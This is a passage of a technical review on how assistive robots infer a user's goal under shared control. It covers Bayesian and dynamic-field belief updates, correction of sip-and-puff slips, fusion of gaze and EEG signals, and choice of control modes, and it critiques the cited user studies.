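Here p lists the probabilities of the n goals and P holds the goal-transition probabilities. The bracket pulls the belief towards equal probabilities, at a speed set by the time constant τ. The last term raises the probabilities of goals that fit the user's input and lowers the others. For each goal, the score ξ sums three measures: how directly the commanded movement points at the goal, how well the commanded rotation agrees with the one the robot's own controller would generate, and how close the hand is to the goal. The function σ squashes the score, and λ sets how strongly each score raises or lowers each goal's probability. After every step, the agent adjusts p so that it remains a valid probability distribution.

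With τ at 10 steps and no goal transitions, the field equation lowers a belief of 0.9 to about 0.65 over ten silent steps, compared with 0.64 for the recursive update with a 0.05 chance of abandoning either cup. When transitions are symmetric, both methods shrink the belief's distance from even odds by a constant factor per step, so a designer can tune one to match the other during silence. Their results differ when transitions are asymmetric. With the rates in the table's last row, the recursive update settles at 0.75 and the field equation at about 0.48 (slightly off even odds, because P appears in the bracket too).

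Gopinath and Argall compared the methods on 500 simulated trips, averaging 615 steps, by a point robot among three to five goals. The simulated person steered straight towards a goal, with some noise, and could change goals every five to eight steps. The simulation deleted commands at random and also removed all commands from one continuous stretch of each trip. The dynamic-field method identified the goal 87.46% of the time, recursive Bayes 87.43% and memory-based prediction 59.15%.

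Memory-based prediction was bound to do poorly with a goal that could change so often. The other two methods were nearly equal in accuracy, which shows that the field method tracks goals about as well as recursive Bayes while commands are arriving. The accuracy figure excludes every moment when the command was zero, so it provides almost no evidence of how the two methods compare at those times.

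Counting those moments might not have helped either. The figure measures only whether the right goal is ranked as most likely, and symmetric decay narrows the gap between the goals without changing their order. Decay does affect the agent's share of control and how easily the next command reverses its belief. When the belief in the upper cup is 0.9, one "down" makes the two cups equally likely. If a silence has first lowered that belief to 0.64, one "down" reduces it to 0.16. A better test would measure how much wrong help the robot gives in the seconds after a pause, with asymmetric transitions in some trials.

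### What the user meant to do

A command that does arrive may be a slip. In their study of unintended operation, Gopinath and colleagues handle this by summing over everything the user might have intended:

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) · Σ P(m | i) · P(i | a)

The unknown a is the movement or mode switch the user wanted, m is the action the interface registered, and the sum runs over the possible intended actions i. P(i | a) describes how well the user remembers the controls, and P(m | i) describes how reliably their breath produces the action they intended. P(a) comes from what the agent knows about the task.

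In vertical mode, a soft sip moves the hand down and a hard sip selects the previous mode. Suppose 10% of soft sips register as hard and 90% of hard sips register correctly. A user who wants the lower cup intends a soft sip 80% of the time, a soft puff 10% and a hard sip 10%. For the upper cup, the soft sip and soft puff figures swap. If the two cups are equally likely, the chance that a sip registered as hard was really soft is one in three. If the agent assigns the lower cup a 90% probability, the chance is 45%. If it treats "down" as the right move and assigns a 98% probability to the user intending it, the chance is 84%.

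Whether the agent can safely correct a slip therefore depends heavily on how much it already knows about the task. The uncorrected hard sip is still worth something, however. Someone who wants the lower cup produces hard sips more often, by accident, so this one raises the belief in the lower cup from 0.5 to 0.63. An agent that took the measured action at face value would have learned nothing about the cups. (The information measure for choosing revealing modes and positions, which comes later, builds on the same model.)

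Gopinath and colleagues calibrated the model for each person with two short tasks. In one, participants saw a picture of a movement or mode switch and chose the breath that would produce it, which measured their memory of the controls. In the other, they saw an instruction such as "Soft Puff" and tried to produce it without feedback, which measured their breath control. Each trial had a five-second limit because time pressure makes both kinds of error more likely.

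The agent stepped in only when its best guess differed from the measured action and the entropy of P(a | m) was below a threshold. It blocked the suspect command in the "filtered" condition and replaced it with the inferred one in the "corrective" condition. The ten participants completed 360 trials of up to 50 seconds each, split equally among these two conditions and one without assistance.

Correction produced the shortest trials and a success rate near 100%, and participants reported a significantly lower workload. Blocking produced the longest trials, longer even than no assistance. With three modes in a loop, two switches the wrong way end in the same place as one switch the right way, so unassisted users could reach the mode they needed by repeating a wrong switch. When the agent blocked wrong switches, users stayed in the same mode until they gave the right breath command. They still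 rated blocking as easier to operate and more efficient than no assistance.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Exactly one action was correct at each point on the prescribed paths, so the agent was in the 84% situation or better throughout and never had to work out which cup the person wanted. Gopinath reports that some participants noticed that even a wrong breath produced the right movement and began to rely on it. The corrections then act as an autopilot that the user triggers by breathing. He suggests switching the corrections off for a while when the pattern of commands shows that a user is relying on them.

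Calibrating only once is another weakness. P(m | i) changes during a session as users tire and saliva collects in the straw, and practice changes P(i | a) over longer periods. Gopinath proposes updating both during use, but this brings back the problem of telling a tired user from one who wants something else.

He also ran simulations with different amounts of each error. When the simulated user knew the controls well, the agent identified the intended command at least 93% of the time, regardless of breath noise. When the user remembered them poorly, accuracy ranged from 36% to 74% and the agent never intervened. Gopinath sensibly concludes that users need proper training, but the formula alone doesn't explain the difference. With the simple noise he used, swapping the two error levels doesn't change the probability of any measured action, so the difference must come from how the simulation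 ran or how it scored a correct guess.

### Filters and vetoes

A smoothed signal needs a different user model from a raw one. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, average joystick input over one second before comparing it with each candidate goal. If an agent updates ten times a second on such an average, a tap lasting a tenth of a second appears in ten updates in a row. Their comparison uses the angle between the input and the movement the goal requires, which doesn't depend on the input's size. If the user does nothing else in that second, an accidental tap would count ten times at full weight.

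Their agent limits the damage by capping the belief in any goal at 0.95. With the two-cup error rates, a capped belief falls to 0.68 after one contrary command and to 0.19 after two, however many commands came before. A goal-transition model also keeps the belief easy to reverse, but unlike a cap, it gradually lowers the belief during every silence.

A dead zone ignores any input below a set strength. This removes tremor and sensor drift, but it also turns weak commands into dropouts. If someone sips for "down" and puffs for "up", and their sips are weaker, the dead zone removes a larger share of their "down" commands. They then appear to want to go up more often than they do. For this user, the absence of a reading is weak evidence for "down", but an agent could use it only if calibration also counted the prompts that produced no reading.

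When a safety veto cancels a movement that would cause a collision, the agent should still use the user's command to update its estimate of the goal. An agent that infers the goal from the robot's path will miss that command, so it will treat a user pushing hard towards a cup behind an obstacle as if they were doing nothing.

Filtering out commands because they disagree with the predicted goal is riskier, since treating unexpected commands as noise also suppresses the first signs that the user has changed their mind. Song and colleagues call this the action-noise dilemma. Some systems return control to the user once the disagreement passes a threshold, but Song and colleagues object that a large disagreement may still be noise and that designers have no principled way to set the threshold.

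Fu and colleagues use such a rule anyway. The robot stops helping when the input points away from the movement that every candidate goal requires. A mistake has little effect in their system because the agent never holds more than 10% of the control. Under a rule that gives the agent 70%, handing control back because of one faulty breath input would be much more disruptive.

### Motion the agent caused

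The loop described earlier, in which the agent counts motion it caused as evidence of the user's goal, can start from a single slip. In this example, the cups are again 10 cm to the right of the gripper, one 10 cm above it and one 10 cm below. A slip has left the agent's belief that the user wants the upper cup at 0.65, which gives the agent 35% of the control under Gopinath and Argall's rule. The user now presses "right" for four steps of 1 cm.

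The agent's share of the control lifts the hand by about 1 cm, leaving it 11.1 cm from the upper cup and 12.7 cm from the lower one. Memory-based prediction, with cost in centimetres, then raises the belief that the user wants the upper cup to about 0.91. This gives the agent its maximum 70% of the control, and the hand climbs faster, although the user has never given a command about height.

The dynamic-field method can lead to the same error through its proximity term. The term is zero beyond a radius R from a goal and grows to 1 at the goal, so it can count for as much as a command aimed straight at that goal. It depends only on the hand's position, so movement added by the agent counts the same as movement added by the user. Gopinath and Argall's dropout simulation, as described, included no assistance, so it couldn't have exposed this error.

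As written, the formula also applies the proximity term when no command arrives. A hand resting near the upper cup would keep raising that cup's probability, so the belief would not fade to uniform as intended. The software can prevent this by switching off the whole input term when there is no command.

Updating on the user's commands alone, as Javdani and colleagues do, removes most of the problem. A correct Bayesian update uses the position to interpret a command and not as evidence in itself. But shortcuts can reintroduce the error. After the agent has lifted the hand by 1 cm, "right" points 55° away from the upper cup and 60° away from the lower one. An agent that scores commands by angle will count every "right" as slight evidence for the upper cup, although a user in horizontal mode cannot move the hand down. To avoid this, the user model has to score each command against the options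 available in the active mode.

Learned priors can have a similar weakness. Song and colleagues' network relies on the robot's path so far, which the controller partly determines during shared control.

People also react to the help they get. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) counts how often the robot's predicted goal switched during a trial. The controller and inference method stayed the same throughout. In both tasks, every type of feedback about the robot's prediction led to fewer switches than no feedback. Since nothing else differed, the extra switches must have come from people adjusting the joystick in response to what they could or couldn't see. An agent that treated each switch as a change of mind would have been wrong about many of them.

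### A change of mind halfway

People change goals, and human observers seem to allow for it. According to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, an early Bayesian model by Baker and colleagues failed to match people's judgements about what someone else was trying to do, but versions that allowed for subgoals and changes of goal did match.

A goal-transition model handles changes of goal by discounting all past actions at the same rate, but some of those actions are still relevant after the change. If a user switches from the upper cup to the lower one, the distance they have already covered to the right is still useful, and only the "up" commands are out of date.

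*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that makes this distinction for cooking, where recipes share many steps. A person and a robot take turns, and the robot has a list of 30 recipes, each with many possible step orders. The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions, chosen so that the actions in each subset could all belong to a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. If no subset still fits any recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed.

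It then looks for earlier actions that are consistent with the new one, trying large subsets first and discarding the steps that few recipes use before the more common ones. After a change of recipe, it is therefore likely to keep the step of fetching fruit and discard a step specific to one dish. The robot records its own actions separately and clears that record at each change, so the yogurt it fetched for the old recipe doesn't count as evidence about the new one.

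Ghose and colleagues tested the agent in simulation on all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes. Runs averaged 28.7 steps when the person made no mistakes. When the simulated person changed recipes, the robot settled on the right one sooner than with Jain and Argall's recursive Bayesian method, and the person and robot wasted fewer steps. This held even when 10% of the person's actions were mistakes. When the goal stayed fixed, the robot stopped guessing wrongly about halfway through with either method.

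They also demonstrated the new method on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook, who began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method quickly detected the switch to a fruit parfait, while recursive Bayes had difficulty detecting it until the last step.

The gain can't be credited to change detection alone, because Ghose and colleagues' robot also chooses its actions so that the person's next step will be revealing, while the recursive Bayesian robot only observes. The set-up also excludes the problems of a breath tube, because neither partner can wait and no action can occur twice. A person steering a robot arm with a single switch pauses constantly and repeats the same command dozens of times.

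Someone may also switch to a goal that is missing from the agent's list. Fu and colleagues therefore have a language model propose new candidate goals as the scene changes, taking into account which earlier goals the user has completed or rejected. They describe this as a particle filter, which tracks a hidden quantity with a changing set of guesses. They treat the usual fixed list as the special case in which the agent guesses only once.

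Twelve people from a university campus tried the system with a joystick. They were about as fast and as successful as when steering without help, but spent less of the time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred it to the alternatives. When the robot had no ready-made skills for a task, they had to steer the whole first attempt, and the robot used a recording of it to write a skill for the next attempt.

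## Adding gaze, muscle and brain signals, and the scene

Some commands carry no information about the goal. For example, a user in horizontal mode sends "right" to reach either cup. But the user may already be looking at the upper cup, and a camera may show that the lower one is empty. The agent can update its belief with this kind of evidence using the same rule it uses for commands.

### Multiplying the evidence

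For each additional signal z, the agent multiplies by one more likelihood:

b′(g) ∝ b(g) · P(u | g, s) · P(z | g, s)

Suppose 70% of a user's glances at the cups land on the cup they want. One glance at the upper cup then raises the belief that the user wants it from 0.5 to 0.7, even in horizontal mode. Under the blending rule described earlier, that is enough to give the agent 70% of the control, its maximum share. If the user later sends "up" in vertical mode, the belief rises to about 0.95.

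The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent given the goal. Once we know which cup the user wants, the command must not help us predict where they will look. Otherwise, the agent counts the same evidence more than once, as Jain's recursive method probably did with closeness and commands.

The crudest way to do this is to treat every sensor reading as independent evidence. An eye tracker that takes 60 readings a second produces 30 during a half-second glance. An agent that multiplies its odds by 7/3 for each reading reaches odds of about 100 billion to one, when the whole glance justified only 7 to 3.

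Two sensors can also pick up the same human error. A joystick user might wear a forearm sensor that measures the electrical activity of the muscles, since a muscle too weak to push the stick may still produce a signal. In vertical mode, the stick and the muscle sensor both register "up". If each signal favours the upper cup by nine to one, multiplying them gives a belief of 0.988 in that cup.

As with two "up" commands in a row, that is too high, because a single detour can produce both readings. The two sensors are independent given the movement the user intends, but not given the goal. The agent should therefore sum over the possible movements i, where e is the muscle reading:

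P(u, e | g, s) = Σ P(i | g, s) · P(u | i) · P(e | i)

If the muscle sensor slips as often as the joystick does, the belief is 0.92. More sensors on the same arm would barely raise it, because they can rule out a slip but not a detour. Gaze would add more because it doesn't pass through the user's hand, although a person steering around an obstacle may well look at it too.

### Where people look

People usually look at an object before they reach for it. In *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation* (2018), Aronson, Admoni and colleagues recorded the eye movements of people steering a robot arm with a joystick. These people instead spent much of the time watching the robot's hand, and glanced at the target to plan a movement or check their progress.

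A planning glance can come before any informative command, when the agent needs it most. *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) later combined gaze with joystick input to predict goals during assistance. The joystick alone predicted goals well when people steered roughly as the noisily rational model assumes. It was less accurate when they had to switch between control modes, and in those cases an earlier prediction from gaze improved the assistance. Assistance that relied on gaze alone performed poorly.

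Users sometimes look at objects they don't want. A user who wants the upper cup may look at the lower one to avoid knocking it over. They may also watch the robot's hand as it passes in front of the lower cup, and the tracker may record this as a look at the cup. The worst case is when the robot moves toward the wrong cup, because the user will probably look where it is going. If the agent counts that look as interest in the cup, it treats an effect of its own mistake as evidence that it was right. The same can happen with motion the agent caused.

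### Letting entropy set the level of autonomy

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) uses gaze and motion together to decide how much control the robot should have. Its agent keeps only fixations, periods of at least 100 milliseconds when the eye moves at less than 30° a second, and discards rapid jumps, during which people see little. The agent multiplies a likelihood for gaze by a likelihood for motion, assuming the two are independent given the goal.

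To limit the effect of noise, the agent keeps 20% of the old belief at each update:

b′(g) = 0.2·b(g) + 0.8·b(g)·P(motion | g)·P(gaze | g)

If the likelihoods peak at 1, a single update can change the odds between two objects by at most a factor of 5. A fixation that spans ten updates could still change them by a factor of nearly ten million, so the smoothing doesn't prevent double counting. The formula also doesn't account for a change of goal.

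The controller then chooses the robot's position by model predictive control, which means planning a few steps ahead, carrying out the start of the plan and planning again. Leaving out rotation and the limits on speed and collisions, it minimises

Ĥ·‖p − p_user‖² + (1 − Ĥ)·Σ b(g)·‖p − g‖²

Here p is the robot's position, p_user is the position the user has commanded, and Ĥ is the entropy of the belief divided by its maximum possible value. The robot follows the user when all goals are equally likely (Ĥ = 1) and goes to the object by itself when the agent is certain (Ĥ = 0), with no need for a threshold.

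With six objects, as in their experiment, the rule gives these weights:

| Belief over six objects | Ĥ | Weight on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 for one, 0.1 for each of the others | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 for each of two, 0 for the others | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 for one, 0.02 for each of the others | 0.27 | 0.73 |

In the third row, the agent can't tell which of two objects the user wants, yet it holds 61% of the control because it has ruled out the other four. Its term in the formula pulls the hand towards the midpoint between the two. That helps from across the table, where both objects lie in roughly the same direction, but close up it pulls the hand away from either object. Entropy summarises the whole belief in one number, which doesn't indicate whether the remaining uncertainty matters for the next movement.

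Twenty participants with an average age of 22 used a game controller to take three items from a tote in a set order, while an eye tracker on the monitor followed their gaze. Both comparison methods also used model predictive control. One weighted its help by the distance to every object, and the other knew the target in advance but helped only once the hand was close.

The entropy controller took 4.4 seconds per item on average, compared with 24.7 for the first method and 11.2 for the second. It also needed less than half as much joystick input as either. People rated it well above the first method for control and for understanding their intentions, but they did not rate it differently from the second.

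These gains are large, but they don't show that gaze helped, because Genua and colleagues leave the comparison with a motion-only version to future work. The second method was given the correct goal from the start, so better knowledge of the goal can't explain the entropy controller's advantage over it. Timing is the more likely explanation, because the entropy controller began to help while the hand was still on its way. It reached 90% confidence after 2.6 seconds on average, more than halfway through a typical pick.

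The paper also describes the motion signal in two ways, as the operator's directional input and as the arm's motion. If the software uses the arm's motion, the agent's own movements affect the belief about what the operator wants. Participants had a fixed list of items, so the experiment didn't test what happens when someone changes their mind halfway to an object.

### Brain signals, and what the assistance adds

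A brain-computer interface estimates the movement a person is trying to make from electrical activity in the brain. Performance can improve when the system decodes that movement more accurately, guesses the person's goal, or carries out the grasp more skilfully once the goal is known. Studies often change more than one of these at a time.

*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) reports an early experiment with two people with tetraplegia. One had had electrodes implanted in the brain two and a half years earlier, the other two months earlier. They used brain signals to move a robot hand along three axes and to open and close its fingers. The assistance used a camera to find objects, memory-based prediction to choose among them, and blending to guide the hand.

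In one test, the participants had to grasp a block or ball and lift it onto a raised surface within two minutes. Neither completed any of their 15 attempts without assistance. With it, the first participant completed 13 of 15 and the second 8 of 15.

Only one object was on the table, so this result didn't depend on guessing which one the person wanted. The agent did infer how they meant to grasp it. But the first participant had already grasped the object in 13 of the 15 unassisted attempts, and failed because they then dropped it or couldn't carry it to the platform. The assistance shaped the fingers, kept the hand from closing too early, and maintained the grip until a strong release signal arrived.

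A second test counted how many times the first participant could move a block in two minutes. The first session was inconclusive, partly because the arm blocked the camera's view of the block. In the second session, the participant made four and seven transfers with assistance and one and none without. The team had smoothed the grasp signal only in the assisted condition, so we can't say how much of the difference came from the smoothing.

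Only the last test required the agent to choose between objects. Two blocks stood 10 to 31 cm apart, and the second participant grasped the correct one in 32 of 36 attempts. Only one of the four failures was caused by a wrong guess about the goal. The team ran no unassisted attempts for comparison because this participant had never managed a grasp without assistance.

Implants require neurosurgery, and UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) notes that after more than two decades they are still limited to small pilot trials. The alternative is electroencephalography (EEG), which records through the scalp with electrodes in a cap and gives a much weaker signal.

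In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested an EEG decoder by itself before adding assistance. The participants were three people without impairments and a man with no movement in his legs. He moved a cursor left or right by attempting to move the leg on that side, up by attempting to move both legs, and down by keeping still. A neural network extracted features from the EEG, and a second stage turned them into a cursor velocity and kept adapting to drift in the signal.

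With the decoder alone, he reached a median of 88% of the on-screen targets, taking about 10 seconds for each. The others reached a median of 100%. These results held over five sessions spread across weeks, although he needed the network retrained for two of them.

Lee and colleagues also checked that the decoder wasn't relying on eye movements, which leave traces in EEG. People who try to move a cursor left also look left. During training, they therefore placed the prompt "left leg" at random positions on the screen, and the cursor moved towards the prompt whenever the decoder detected the correct action. Afterwards, the network's internal features predicted the target's position 8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from chance. This check also matters for fusion, because an agent that combined an eye tracker with a decoder that relied on eye movements would count the same glance twice.

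The team then added software "copilots". The cursor copilot, trained in simulation, steered towards likely targets. According to the published abstract, as reproduced by Special Education Today, the paralysed participant's rate of hitting targets rose 3.9 times.

The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives each participant's results with a robot arm. The task was to pick up one of four blocks and put it on one of four crosses. The paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. With the copilot, the other three improved from 10 to 25 successes in 32 attempts, from 3 to 8 in 16, and from 12 to 30 in 32. In a longer task, the paralysed participant used the copilot to move four blocks to four places in about six and a half minutes, which he could not do without it.

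These gains should not be credited to inferring the goal, because the arm's copilot did very little of that. A camera found the blocks and crosses, and the arm picked up or put down a block whenever it came within 2.5 cm of a suitable spot. Neighbouring blocks were at least 12 cm apart, so there was seldom more than one option within range. The person still had to steer the arm nearly all the way, and the copilot took over the part that needed precision.

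An earlier version did guess the target, by scoring each possible one on its distance and on the direction the person was steering. In four of the paralysed participant's seven long trials, the arm acted only on the target with the best score. It twice failed to put down a block at a cross it had reached, and once picked up the wrong block. For targets this far apart, waiting until the hand arrived seems to have worked better than guessing.

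How much this says about the people who most need such systems is uncertain. The paralysed participant had lost the use of his legs, not his arms, so he could have used a joystick. The team also tried two other people with paraplegia for a day each and went no further, because their attempted leg movements didn't change the EEG enough to decode. (The supplement points out that other actions might have worked for them.)

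A higher score can also hide a loss of control. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) argues that, in shared autonomy generally, the task succeeds but the user's part in it becomes unclear if the assistance dominates the movement. It recommends that studies report both the decoder's performance and the assistance policy, including when the system acts by itself, asks for confirmation or hands control back. Lee and colleagues' separate test of the decoder and the published distance rule provide much of this information.

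Some signals are better suited to starting an action than to choosing one. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, seven able-bodied people wore a motorised arm exoskeleton that carried out a drinking task step by step. They triggered each step with EEG or with the electrical signals that eye movements produce. Three quarters of the steps started within 1.9 seconds with eye signals and 4.1 seconds with EEG. The order of the steps was fixed, so the user only had to give a reliable signal to start each one.

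### Reading the scene

A camera shows what the user could sensibly do next, which gives the agent a better starting belief. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gets this knowledge from vision-language models, which are large AI models trained on images and text. In the paper's example, a user steers a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. The user almost certainly means to pour the pasta into the pot, even if the jar is closer to the laptop.

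In Casper, a model first lists feasible pairs of an action and an object in the scene, such as "pick up the apple". A second model receives recent camera images, with the gripper highlighted and an arrow showing its motion, and picks the most likely item on the list. The software runs this second step several times in parallel and suggests an action aloud only when enough of the answers agree. The user keeps steering until they press a key to confirm the suggestion, and then the robot takes over.

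Thirteen able-bodied people tried Casper on a mobile robot with two arms. They used it to fetch pasta from a shelf and pour it, carry a toy to another table, and open several kinds of door. Liu and colleagues compared Casper with steering without assistance and with two methods that choose the target by the gripper's distance from each object. One of these methods is the recursive update described earlier, with distance as its only evidence.

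| Method | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | 88.9% | 218.5 s |
| No assistance | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Recursive Bayes, distance only | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| Distance rule | 40.3% | 248.0 s |

The two distance methods did far worse than no assistance, even though Casper's models supplied the action and the methods only had to choose the object. One person who used the recursive method asked, "Would it accelerate towards me and hit me?" A version that also used the joystick commands was about as accurate on recorded data, so the missing commands don't explain the failure. The methods didn't account for whether an object suited the action, so they could choose a box of sweetener as the place to pour pasta because it was nearby.

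Agreement between several runs of one model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs share the same training and images and so tend to make the same mistakes. If the model always predicts that pasta goes in the pot, ten runs will agree on the pot even when this user wants to put it elsewhere. The check did reduce false predictions in Liu and colleagues' tests, mainly by making the system wait when the motion was still ambiguous, but it can't do much about a mistake the model makes consistently.

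The list of candidates can also exclude what the user wants. Casper instructs the first model to drop tasks the robot has already done and to assume the robot won't pick up the same object twice. Someone who puts a toy down and then wants it back would have to control the robot manually to fetch it. Casper also treats every intent as an action on an object, which leaves out how the person would like the action done.

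The input was not sparse either. Participants steered with a device that senses movement in six directions at once, and Casper's accuracy kept improving until it had about 100 time steps of steering history. Someone using a sip-and-puff tube would produce that much evidence far more slowly, but would also gain more from a system that can complete a whole pour after one confirmation.

### Calibration, cost and privacy

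Each extra sensor adds a likelihood that someone has to measure and keep up to date. Suppose the agent has learned that 70% of a user's glances land on the cup they want. By late afternoon the user is tired, and their glances are split evenly between the cups. The glances no longer indicate which cup the user wants, but until the next calibration the agent will keep raising its belief in whichever cup the user looks at, as if glances were still 70% accurate. A poorly calibrated signal can therefore make the agent's belief less accurate than it would be without the signal.

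The practical burdens differ by sensor. Genua and colleagues could fix their eye tracker to a monitor because the operators watched the robot on a screen. Someone sitting beside a real arm would probably need to wear one, and the software would have to work out which object they were looking at. An EEG cap has to be put on before each use and is conspicuous, which some people may not accept for a modest gain in accuracy. Casper's users complained about waiting for the robot to respond.

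Gaze and brain activity also raise a privacy problem that a joystick doesn't. People can decide not to press a switch, but they can't stop looking at things, and a record of their gaze may show which person or medicine holds their attention. Brain recordings also contain more than intended movements. Lee and colleagues could tell from the EEG whether it came from the first or second half of a session. They also had to abandon a session when their paralysed participant had severe phantom pain and they couldn't train a good decoder. Routine logs of decoder performance could therefore reveal roughly when someone was in pain.

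Their training method suggests a partial remedy, since it kept eye position out of the features the decoder used. The raw recording still contains eye position, so a careful design would process the signals on the device and delete them after updating the belief. Users should also be able to switch off a sensor without losing the robot's help. If each signal enters the belief as a separate factor, the agent can leave out that sensor's factor and keep the rest.

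## Choosing the control mode or robot position that makes the next command revealing

Gopinath and Argall left extra sensors out of their system because they wanted an add-on that people could afford and would adopt. Their agent instead tries to get more information from the interface the user already has, by choosing the situation in which the user gives the next command.

### Legible motion and its inverse

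The idea comes from research on the opposite problem, in which a person tries to infer a robot's goal. A robot's motion is legible if someone watching can tell early which goal it is heading for. Suppose a robot is fetching the upper cup by itself and can move along only one axis at a time. An observer can tell the goal at once if the robot goes up and then right, but has to guess for half the trip if it goes right first, even though both paths are the same length.

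*Legible Shared Autonomy* credits Dragan and colleagues with the formal definition, which selects the path that gives observers the best chance of inferring the goal correctly. It also offers a measure for single movements. For a movement a in situation s, and a goal g\* that the robot wants to make clear, the measure is

L(a) = log P(a | g\*, s) − log max P(a | g, s)

where the maximum runs over the other goals. It compares how well the movement fits g\* with how well it fits the most easily confused alternative. With the rates from the two-cup table and base-2 logarithms, moving right scores 0 and moving up scores about 3.2 for the upper cup.

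*Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation* (Gopinath and Argall, 2017) defines inverse legibility as the property of human actions that lets a robot infer the person's goal quickly and confidently. It would be unreasonable to ask someone who steers with their head to exaggerate their movements, as a robot can be programmed to do, and the user may not know which goals the robot is confusing. The algorithm therefore lets users move as they normally would and selects the control mode in which those movements reveal most about their goal.

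For the two cups, that means switching to vertical mode at the start. The user has to move the hand both up and across anyway, so the switch changes only the order of the movements. One "up" command then raises the belief in the upper cup to 0.9, so the blending rule gives the agent its full share of control and the hand moves diagonally.

The extra effort is not always so small. On an arm with seven modes, the most revealing one might be a rotation that the user won't need until the end of the task, so they would have to switch away and come back to it later.

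### Projecting the belief forward

In 2020, Gopinath and Argall chose the mode by simulating what would happen to the belief in each one:

1. Take one dimension of movement, such as up and down, and simulate the hand moving along it at a constant speed in each direction.
2. At every simulated step, update the belief as if the user had commanded that movement, using the dynamic-field method described earlier.
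3. Score the projected belief with four features, three at a near moment and one that also looks at a later moment.
4. Add the scores for the two directions, then add up all the dimensions in each control mode, and switch to the mode with the highest total.

The three near-term features are the probability of the leading goal (Γ), its lead over the runner-up (Ω), and the sum of the differences between all pairs of goals (Λ). The fourth feature, Υ, measures how fast the probabilities keep moving apart between the near and the later moment, per unit of distance. The score for one direction is

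D = w·(Γ·Λ·Ω) + (1 − w)·Υ

with the weight w set to 0.5.

For the two cups, suppose we use the simpler Bayesian update and 1 cm of movement per command. After one "up", the belief is 0.9 and 0.1, so Γ is 0.9 and Λ and Ω are both 0.8. The product of all three is 0.576. A second "up" changes the belief to 0.988 and 0.012, so the gap between the two probabilities grows by 0.176 over that centimetre. The score is 0.38 for "up" and the same for "down", which gives vertical mode a total of 0.75. In horizontal mode the belief never changes, so the total is 0.

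The formula picks the right mode here, but it has no deeper justification. Υ depends on the unit of length. In metres it would be 17.6 instead of 0.176 and would outweigh the other three features. Gopinath and Argall report that the method worked less well with only some of the features, and conclude that it needs the combination.

A more basic weakness is that the score measures how far the belief would move, whether or not it should. Suppose one cup is directly to the right and another is above it. In horizontal mode, the user will press "right" for either cup, but a method that scores commands by angle will favour the lower cup, as explained earlier. The projection then wrongly shows horizontal mode separating the two goals, so the agent may choose a mode that makes it confident without good reason.

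In simulations from Gopinath's dissertation, the choice of the most revealing control dimension depended heavily on the inference method. He computed that dimension at 2,000 points around a simulated arm, with goals spread mainly along two of the three axes. An agent that scored goals by the direction of the command chose one of those two axes at 95% of the points, compared with 51% for an agent that used only the hand's distance from each goal. The distance-based agent had no basis for choosing at a further 18% of the points, because every goal was out of range. Where it could choose, it picked one of the two axes slightly less often than random selection would have.

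Gopinath also tested a simplification in the method, which projects movement only along the axes even though a joystick user can push diagonally. He moved the simulated hand in random directions within the chosen mode and recomputed the best mode, which was unchanged 89% of the time with three goals and 86% with five.

### Eight people with a request button

Gopinath and Argall tested the 2020 method with eight people, aged 31 on average, using the six-dimensional arm and two interfaces described at the start. They don't describe any participants as having a motor impairment, and they leave a study with motor-impaired people to future work.

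One task was to reach for one of five objects. The other was to pour a cup's contents into one of two containers and then put the cup down in one of two places. Blending was on in every trial. In the manual trials, participants did all the mode switching themselves. In the other trials, they also had a button that made the agent switch to the mode it rated most revealing, and they had to press it at least once. Participants had about half an hour of training, during which the researchers told them what the button was for.

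With the head array, participants pressed significantly fewer buttons in total, even counting the requests. With the joystick, they made significantly fewer mode switches by hand, but the requests offset this reduction. Completion times did not differ. Participants succeeded less often with the request button (148 of 160 trials, 92.5%) than in manual trials (94 of 96, 97.9%), though with so few failures the difference could be due to chance. Of the 14 failures, 13 came in the pouring task.

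Gopinath and Argall suggest that people pressed fewer buttons because the agent helped more in the revealing mode. I doubt this explains most of the reduction, because the agent's average share of control rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, which was not a significant difference. A simpler explanation is that the request button worked as a shortcut. One press of it can replace up to six presses of the switch behind the head, which steps through the seven modes in one direction. A button that jumped to any useful mode might have saved as many presses. Automatic switching to the fastest mode, which improved performance in earlier work they cite, would have made a good comparison.

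The timing of the requests fits the method's purpose better. People made most of them early in a trial, when the agent had the least information about their goal, though they spread them out more with the head array. But participants often asked for a revealing mode and then switched out of it without moving the robot. The agent updates its belief only on movement commands, so these requests gave it no information.

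Participants may not have understood how their commands helped the agent. They also had to wait 2 to 2.5 seconds while it computed the best mode, though Gopinath and Argall propose removing this delay by computing the modes in advance. Most participants preferred having the button, but only four of the eight thought it was more user-friendly. Participants agreed only mildly (4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7) that the chosen modes made the task easier.

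### Counting the bits

Gopinath and colleagues replaced the four features with mutual information in their 2022 study with Thompson. Mutual information here is the expected fall in entropy from seeing the next command. They also let the agent move the robot, so it chooses a position as well as a mode. They call such a change a contextual nudge.

To derive the measure, start with Bayes' rule. After a measured action m, the belief in a goal changes by the ratio

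b′(g) / b(g) = P(m | g, s) / P(m | s)

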